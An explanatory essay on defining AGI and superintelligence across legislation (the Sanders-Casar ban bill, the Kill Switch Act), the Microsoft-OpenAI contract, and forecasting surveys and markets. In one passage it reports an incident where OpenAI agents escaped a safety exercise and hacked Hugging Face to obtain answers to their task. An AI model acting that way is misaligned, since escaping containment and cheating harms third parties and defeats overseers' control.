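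In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November in *What's In A Name?* So in federal documents, the term Bostrom uses for an intellect far beyond any human one now covers everything that counted as AI before the order, including email spam filters.

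This has produced a dispute that is partly about words. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump said at the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence". The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban it. Trump meant AI in general, while Sanders and Casar meant machines that surpass people in most fields. They would disagree even without the word, because Trump also refused to rein in the most advanced systems, but their uses of "superintelligence" don't reveal this disagreement.

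### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders announced his plan for *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the first summary, he and Casar proposed to ban any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. It would make the general solver headset illegal, and the San Diego researchers who wrote in *Nature* would presumably say that it would ban existing models too.

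The sponsors had narrowed the definition by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The general solver now falls outside this part of the ban because it only equals a competent person. The arithmetic headset also falls outside it because it surpasses everyone in only one domain. But a court would still have to decide which people the machine must surpass and how to count domains. Ratings in *Levels of AGI* are unstable because they depend on the same choices.

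A system can also count as superintelligent if it is able to destroy or disempower humanity. That could include a program that only designs deadly viruses. It makes sense to ban such a program, but it wouldn't be superintelligent as Bostrom defines the term, and nobody could confirm by experiment that it qualifies.

The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" extends its ban much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports the capacities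 to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

Reason's objection is that AI already in use has these traits. In the first trait, "automate" might mean doing all of AI research without people, which today's models don't do, or doing parts of it, which they do every day. "Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. A jury would probably consider a doubling great. The sponsors also state in their own press release that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI".

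The hacking trait supports the same conclusion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

So Reason is right that the bill would reach today's strongest systems. The sponsors intended this, since their press release promises to "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. Casar also said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, which is consistent with the list, since an arithmetic headset has none of the traits. People who think today's strongest models are too dangerous will see the wide reach as the bill's main virtue. The fair complaint is about the title, because someone who supports a ban on superintelligence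 may not realise that the bill would outlaw a model she uses at work.

Other traits may catch systems that the sponsors don't fear. If "deceive humans" covers any false impression, it covers GPT-4.5 when prompted to play a human character, and perhaps even ELIZA. If "modify its own functions" has no further limits, it covers Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own settings in the 1940s. A judge would probably read both phrases more narrowly, but a developer shouldn't have to rely on that. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, according to Reason.

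The bill has not become law. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the original bill uses this phrase once and never defines it. The drafters of a skinny bill would first have to decide where the system's boundary lies. If a model proposes each improvement and a researcher approves it, the model alone hasn't improved itself, but the laboratory as a whole may be improving just as fast. A ban that applied only when no person was involved would encourage companies to add a nominal human approval step. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban, so they will have to decide where to draw the boundary too.

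### Definitions that use a number, a list or a secret test

Lawmakers can avoid words like "deceive" by choosing something an inspector can measure. The Sanders-Casar bill's temporary pause on advanced AI covers systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. Officials can check the number from a company's records without deciding what intelligence is. But a developer can stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and make the model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

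The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses money to define which AI systems it covers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that a system would be covered if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If computing prices halved, a developer could train a $150 million model for $75 million, and the law would not cover it even though the model was the same. The law also would not cover a company's most capable model if only its own staff used it, however dangerous the model was. This gap is strange in a bill about losing control of AI, since the model that OpenAI used to produce its hundreds of mathematical manuscripts was unreleased.

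Requiring several traits together makes a definition narrower. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI risks. The bill describes superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control. The general solver headset might meet the second condition, but it fails the first because it stops after each answer. This definition is sensible if the worry is about machines that act alone, but it would leave out a very capable tool that helped a person build a weapon.

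The White House took a different approach in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an order that told agencies to develop classified tests for deciding which models are "covered frontier models" and left the final decision to the National Security Agency. Developers can't easily train a model to stay just below a threshold they don't know. Officials can also update the tests as models improve, without waiting for Congress. But outsiders can't check the agency's decisions, and developers may not know in advance whether the order applies to their next model.

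### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the most valuable definition of AGI was in a private contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as rather vague and says that only OpenAI could trigger it. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to declare its latest model an AGI, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to dispute that.

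Accountants could apply the profit test that the companies reportedly considered, with a threshold of about $100 billion, but it doesn't measure intelligence. It would count an arithmetic headset that sold well enough and exclude a general solver that its maker gave away.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract's AGI clause in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Willison, a programmer who collected the successive versions of the clause, quotes a separate rule that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

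The panel stopped OpenAI from judging its own claim, but appointing a panel doesn't establish what its members should look for. Five experts who each preferred a different one of the previous section's definitions could examine the same model and disagree without any of them making a mistake. The fixed dates were more useful because they limited how much money depended on the answer.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to get the definition right, but two months later they found it easier to do without one and amended the agreement again to drop the clause. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms would provide "long-term clarity". So when Greg Brockman said in September that he thought AGI had arrived, his opinion no longer affected Microsoft's rights.

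### Testing a draft before adopting it

The town council can't drop its definition so easily, because it wants a second engineer to check certain bridges. Its draft by-law covers designs where no engineer chose the type of structure, and Maria can test it on the machines described earlier. The by-law applies when the footbridge device chooses an arch by itself, but not when an engineer chooses a steel truss and uses a headset only to work out how thick its members should be.

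Paul then asks how the maker could avoid the check. The easiest way would be to add a menu where the engineer clicks "arch" before the device starts. The device would still do everything else. The draft is too narrow even if nobody cheats, because a footbridge can collapse from a bad joint when an engineer chose the structure.

Maria could rewrite the definition to cover any design in which software chose the structure, the main dimensions or the joints. The menu would no longer help the maker, but the by-law would cover nearly every bridge designed with a computer, including the truss. The council can solve this as the EU did, by keeping the wide definition and applying the duty only where a mistake would be serious. It could require the second check for bridges that carry the public and exempt a plank across a garden stream.

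## Write the definition into a forecast

A forecaster has to choose the wording now and keep it until the forecast's date arrives, whereas the council can amend its by-law next year if it turns out badly. Some prominent predictions about AI have no resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for judging whether a prediction came true.

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report*. The last was "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich takes marking seriously. He scored his previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and where a prediction had several conditions he required all of them to be met. But he didn't define AGI, so nobody can mark this one. By the San Diego researchers' definition the prediction was true before he published it,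 and by the definition in OpenAI's charter it may still be false at the end of 2027.

### Every task and every job

Katja Grace, whose reading group argued about Bostrom's book, has also surveyed AI researchers three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All of them had recently published at one of six leading venues, and 15 per cent of those invited took part. Their forecasts are now out of date, but the survey is still excellent evidence about the effect of wording, because it included two versions of almost the same question.

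One version asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions told respondents to ignore the advantages of simply being human, as when someone serves on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50 per cent:

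| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates should be nearly the same, because a job is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet in 2023 the researchers put the date for jobs 69 years later. A different group of 352 researchers put the dates even further apart in the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), so the gap isn't an accident of one sample.

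Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. The wording alone may have changed people's answers, or respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents also had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

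The last of these seems most likely to have a large effect. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give the date for that job. The assumption about science could hardly account for 69 years unless respondents thought a major disruption very likely. A future survey could test this by leaving out the questions about particular jobs.

Even specialists misread the wording. People answering the question were told not to consider adoption, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Given the instruction, the time needed for deployment should not explain the later date.

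The form of the answer requested also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI. They asked half for the years by which HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and this group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and this group put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

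Making the definition easier to meet, on the other hand, seems to have made little difference to forecasts. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) required machines to do only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task, but the median answer was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Grace's respondents gave almost exactly the same answer in 2016 and 2022 about every task. The surveys reached different people, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, many respondents seem to answer from a general impression of "human-level AI", which the surrounding questions can shift more easily than the definition can.

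Readers also need to know whether a forecast is a median or a mean. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among people from conferences on AGI, the median year given for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 and the mean was 2073. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, so a few very late guesses pulled up the mean.

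None of these dates is a good guide to the future now. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Three years later, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by one model.

### Whether a machine that needs a thought is "unaided"

The HLMI question doesn't define "unaided". Suppose the general solver headset improves until it can do every task better and more cheaply than a human worker, but only after its wearer has thought of the task.

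A sensible definition of "unaided" lets the machine receive the brief a human worker would receive, and nothing more. Ruling out all human involvement would exclude the headset, but also every machine that waits for a request, and we don't say that an architect needs help with her designs because she waits for a client. Under the sensible definition, the headset passes if it can finish the design after its wearer thinks "a footbridge, forty metres, no pier", but not if it also needs her to think "try a truss".

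"Every task" is also hard to apply because people get paid to decide what a town should build. If the wearer always has to make that decision, the headset hasn't mastered every task. But she could ask it what the town needs, and it might give a better answer than the council would. She would then only have to make the first request, just as a company's owner gives the staff their first instruction. So the headset can probably qualify, but a forecaster who wants to exclude machines that never start anything by themselves should say so.

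If the wearer has to spend an hour on each job, the cost of the machine's work should also include that hour, and perhaps a share of her surgery. However capable she and the headset are together, the pair never counts as HLMI, because the definition compares machines with human workers. The surveys therefore provide no forecast of when amplified people might become superhuman.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

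The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Within a year, OpenAI's models had produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

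The phrase "or substantially assist" makes this question easier to settle, because nobody has to decide how much credit belongs to people. But we also learn less about the machine from a "yes", since the answer might be "yes" even if a mathematician found the main idea herself and left a year's worth of calculation to a computer.

The panel gave its dates for AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out a much fuller definition than Grace's. The system must:

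- be on sale;
- outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The definition compares the system with what professionals achieved in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better at their jobs by using AI. It is more lenient than HLMI about cost, since a machine three times as expensive as an engineer could qualify.

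The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panellists first estimated the chance of that, with a median of 80 per cent, and then said when AGI would arrive if it did. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent. To reach 50 per cent overall, the conditional figure has to be 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional figure was 75 per cent for 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the even chance at about 2057. Quoting the survey as "AGI by 2050" therefore makes the forecast several years too early.

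The question also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panellists making the forecasts agree that it has. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will take another ten years to admit it should therefore answer 2045. A footnote to the Institute's article describes the question as being about "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of tasks, which isn't what the full definition requires, so a person who read only the footnote would have the wrong comparison group.

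The panel's short-range questions are much easier to mark. One was about the longest software task an AI can complete with 80 per cent success, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. The median expert expected this measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts were probably too cautious, and we can judge that without defining intelligence.

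Others made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, though AI experts did too. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though someone can be wrong about the next year's software tests and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

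### Two questions about "general AI"

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests:

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
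| Exams | School-leavers' mathematics at the 75th percentile, after training on fewer than ten past papers | At least 75 per cent in every subject of a large question set, and 90 per cent on average |
| Language or code | 90 per cent on sentences where one must work out what a pronoun refers to | 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

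The forecast date for general AI has moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues put the median at about 2070 in 2020. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that it was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. By the second half of 2026 it was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has changed less, and it has moved both later and earlier. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, it was November 2027 in late 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 soon after.

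Forecasters were still waiting for a weakly general AI when some researchers thought that AGI had already arrived. In February 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tests met and only the Atari game outstanding, Blockchain News reports. But different models had passed those three, and the question requires one system to pass all four. It may therefore stay open mainly because no developer is interested enough in the 1984 game to run the test.

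Two of the other conditions are also out of date. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen far more than ten past exam papers, so a strict judge could reject it even if it gets every question right.

The criteria for general AI are more demanding, but they also cover only part of what people mean by the term. None of them requires a system to remember next week what it learned today, or to do a whole job. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives the full wording, which requires the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, report its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a bundle of separate specialist programs. The wording doesn't specify whether a harness that keeps the model's notes is part of the system, and a harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of games from 62.7 to 99.9 per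 cent.

In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, people bet on whether the first system to pass will deserve the name AGI. The price implied a 76 per cent chance that it won't. That is weak evidence, because very few people had bet and only with play money, but the doubt is reasonable.

Sarma and colleagues argue that such questions give earlier dates than surveys do because a narrow target is easier to hit. That is probably part of why the Metaculus forecast was 2030 and the expert panel's was 2050. But a narrow target can also make the date later. A system that could run a company might not meet the target until somebody gave it robot hands to build a model Ferrari.

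The Metaculus question about general AI can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. These alternatives let the question resolve even if nobody runs the test. They also make the forecast partly about what a company will say, and a company may have reasons to claim early that its system could pass.

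### Forecasts about effects

We can avoid judging minds by forecasting AI's effects on the world. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as economic growth ten times as fast as before.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd likes this definition because it focuses on what matters most and includes narrow systems. A program that was brilliant at scientific research but useless at everything else could be transformative without being an AGI. The definition also makes it unnecessary to decide whether the engineer, her device or the pair is intelligent, because the forecast would come true in any case if people with such devices rebuilt the world's infrastructure in five years.

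Todd objects that we can't use the definition to identify which systems would have such effects. We also have to wait for the effects before we can apply it. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. A forecaster could correctly predict when a machine will exist and still look wrong for a generation because managers were slow to adopt it or a new law delayed its use. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

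The same forecasters can give these events very different probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 75 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but only about a 3 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year by then.

The expert panel of 2026, by contrast, seems to have thought AI more likely to become at least as important as agriculture by 2040 than to reach AGI by 2039. Its members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance to level 9 or 10. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80 per cent). The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but the order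 makes sense if AI can transform society before it can do every office job.

The two results differ partly because "effects" is ambiguous. Growth above 15 per cent is an exact and extremely demanding test, while "as important as agriculture" leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. A group that expects a great deal from AI may still expect it to add very little to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, most of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the median forecast for growth was 2.5 per cent a year.

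Todd would rather forecast particular abilities, such as automating all the coding at an AI company, or most remote work for what a skilled person charges. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has predicted dates for several such milestones. Lee reports that its co-founder Daniel Kokotajlo expects the fully automated coder in 2028. This is a better target than "AGI" because it specifies the work and the workers, but it still needs a test. Todd suggests that AI has taken over AI research when progress would slow down more without the AI than without all the human researchers. This criterion is clear, but companies are unlikely to dismiss their researchers to test it.

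### Was Vinge right?

In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, adding that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yet the same essay says a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve people working with computers, so it is unclear whether this team already counted.

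Suppose it did, and top marks in every written test were enough. Then greater-than-human intelligence already existed in 1993, twelve years before the earliest date that wouldn't have surprised him, and his forecast was wrong on the day he made it. Since he obviously didn't think so, he must have required more than test scores.

On another reading, a machine has to do it alone and has to surpass people by a wide margin in almost every field, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. No machine had done this by December 2026. AI models had solved mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, but none had met Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee. So the thirty-year version of the forecast failed in 2023, and the version that ends in 2030 is still open. If the machine must also be "awake", as Vinge wrote of his first route, we may never be able to tell whether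 the forecast came true, because there is no agreed test for that.

His own description suggests a third standard, the speed of progress. He wrote that progress would become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. The greater intelligence could be a person with a machine or a machine alone. AI is already speeding up AI research at some companies, but he expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and a doubling in the pace of one company's work is not a runaway. By this standard too, his forecast has not yet come true, and its deadline is 2030.

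Vinge quotes an older forecast that is easy to check because it has a clear definition and sets a deadline. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The word "machine" excludes a PhD using a workstation, and "all" excludes a chess computer. No machine met the definition by the end of the century, though one failure doesn't prove that a forecaster who said "more probable than not" was unreasonable.

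### Four conditions are harder than one

People can misjudge the odds of even a well-worded forecast. Suppose a forecast requires a machine to pass four tests by 2030, and each is 80 per cent likely by then. The whole forecast is probably less likely than that, though people may put it at about 80 per cent too.

If a forecaster gives a machine an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests, its chance of passing all four depends on how the tests are related. If they are independent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41 per cent. If a machine that passes one always passes the rest, it is 80 per cent.

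Real tests usually lie in between, because the same advances help with several of them. Say there is a 75 per cent chance that AI progress is fast, which gives AI a 95 per cent chance of passing each test, and a 25 per cent chance that it is slow, which gives AI a 35 per cent chance of passing each. The overall chance of passing each test is still 80 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. The chance of passing all four is 61 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴ = 0.61.

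If passing *any* of the four tests is enough and the tests are independent, the chance is 99.8 per cent, because the machine would have to fail all four to miss (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). So a forecaster who doesn't specify "and" or "or" could mean anything from 41 to nearly 100 per cent. Adding a robotics test like the model Ferrari lowers the odds more than adding another exam would, because robots and exam questions depend on rather different advances.

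If a definition requires machines to master every one of 100 occupations, and they have a 99 per cent chance of mastering each by some date, the chance that they will have mastered all of them by then is only 37 per cent, assuming the occupations are independent. Anyone who wants to know when AI will do most work should ask about most occupations, because a forecast about all of them depends on the last one machines master.

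### A checklist for resolution criteria

A forecaster should settle seven things before giving a date:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Whether the model may use a harness, other programs or a robot, and whether several models may share the tests |
| Human help | What a person may tell the system, and whether anyone may correct its work |
| Range of tasks | A list or a way of drawing a sample, and whether the system needs all, most or any of them |
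| Comparison group | Which people, with which tools, and in which year |
| Cost | The highest price allowed, including the time of anyone who has to operate the system |
| Judge | Who decides, from what evidence, and whether they gain from the answer |
| Stale test | What replaces a test that leaks, disappears or no longer measures the ability, and what happens if nobody runs it |

The person who predicted in 2020 that an AI would be designing bridges by 2030 settled none of these, so Maria and Paul could still disagree about whether the footbridge device fulfils the forecast. They could have agreed on something like this instead:

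By 31 December 2030, a system that anyone can buy will design footbridges for 20 new sites, and at 18 or more of them its design will be at least as good as the median design from ten practising engineers. The engineers may use their usual software. The system includes everything its maker supplies except people. Its user may tell it only the span, the load, the ground conditions and the budget, by thought or by keyboard, and a log must record exactly what it received. Producing each design, including the user's time, must cost no more than an engineer's normal fee. Three engineers with no stake in the result will judge all the designs without knowing who or what produced them. If the sites become public before the test, the judges will choose new ones. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the forecast is void.

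A stricter forecaster might change the last sentence to count an untested system as a failure. Paul may also want sites with soft ground, since a catalogue of stored drawings would pass a test on 20 easy ones. He and Maria can argue about that before the test, while neither knows the result. Using the engineer's thoughts wouldn't disqualify the device as long as the log contained only the four permitted facts, but getting help from a hidden designer in another town would disqualify it.
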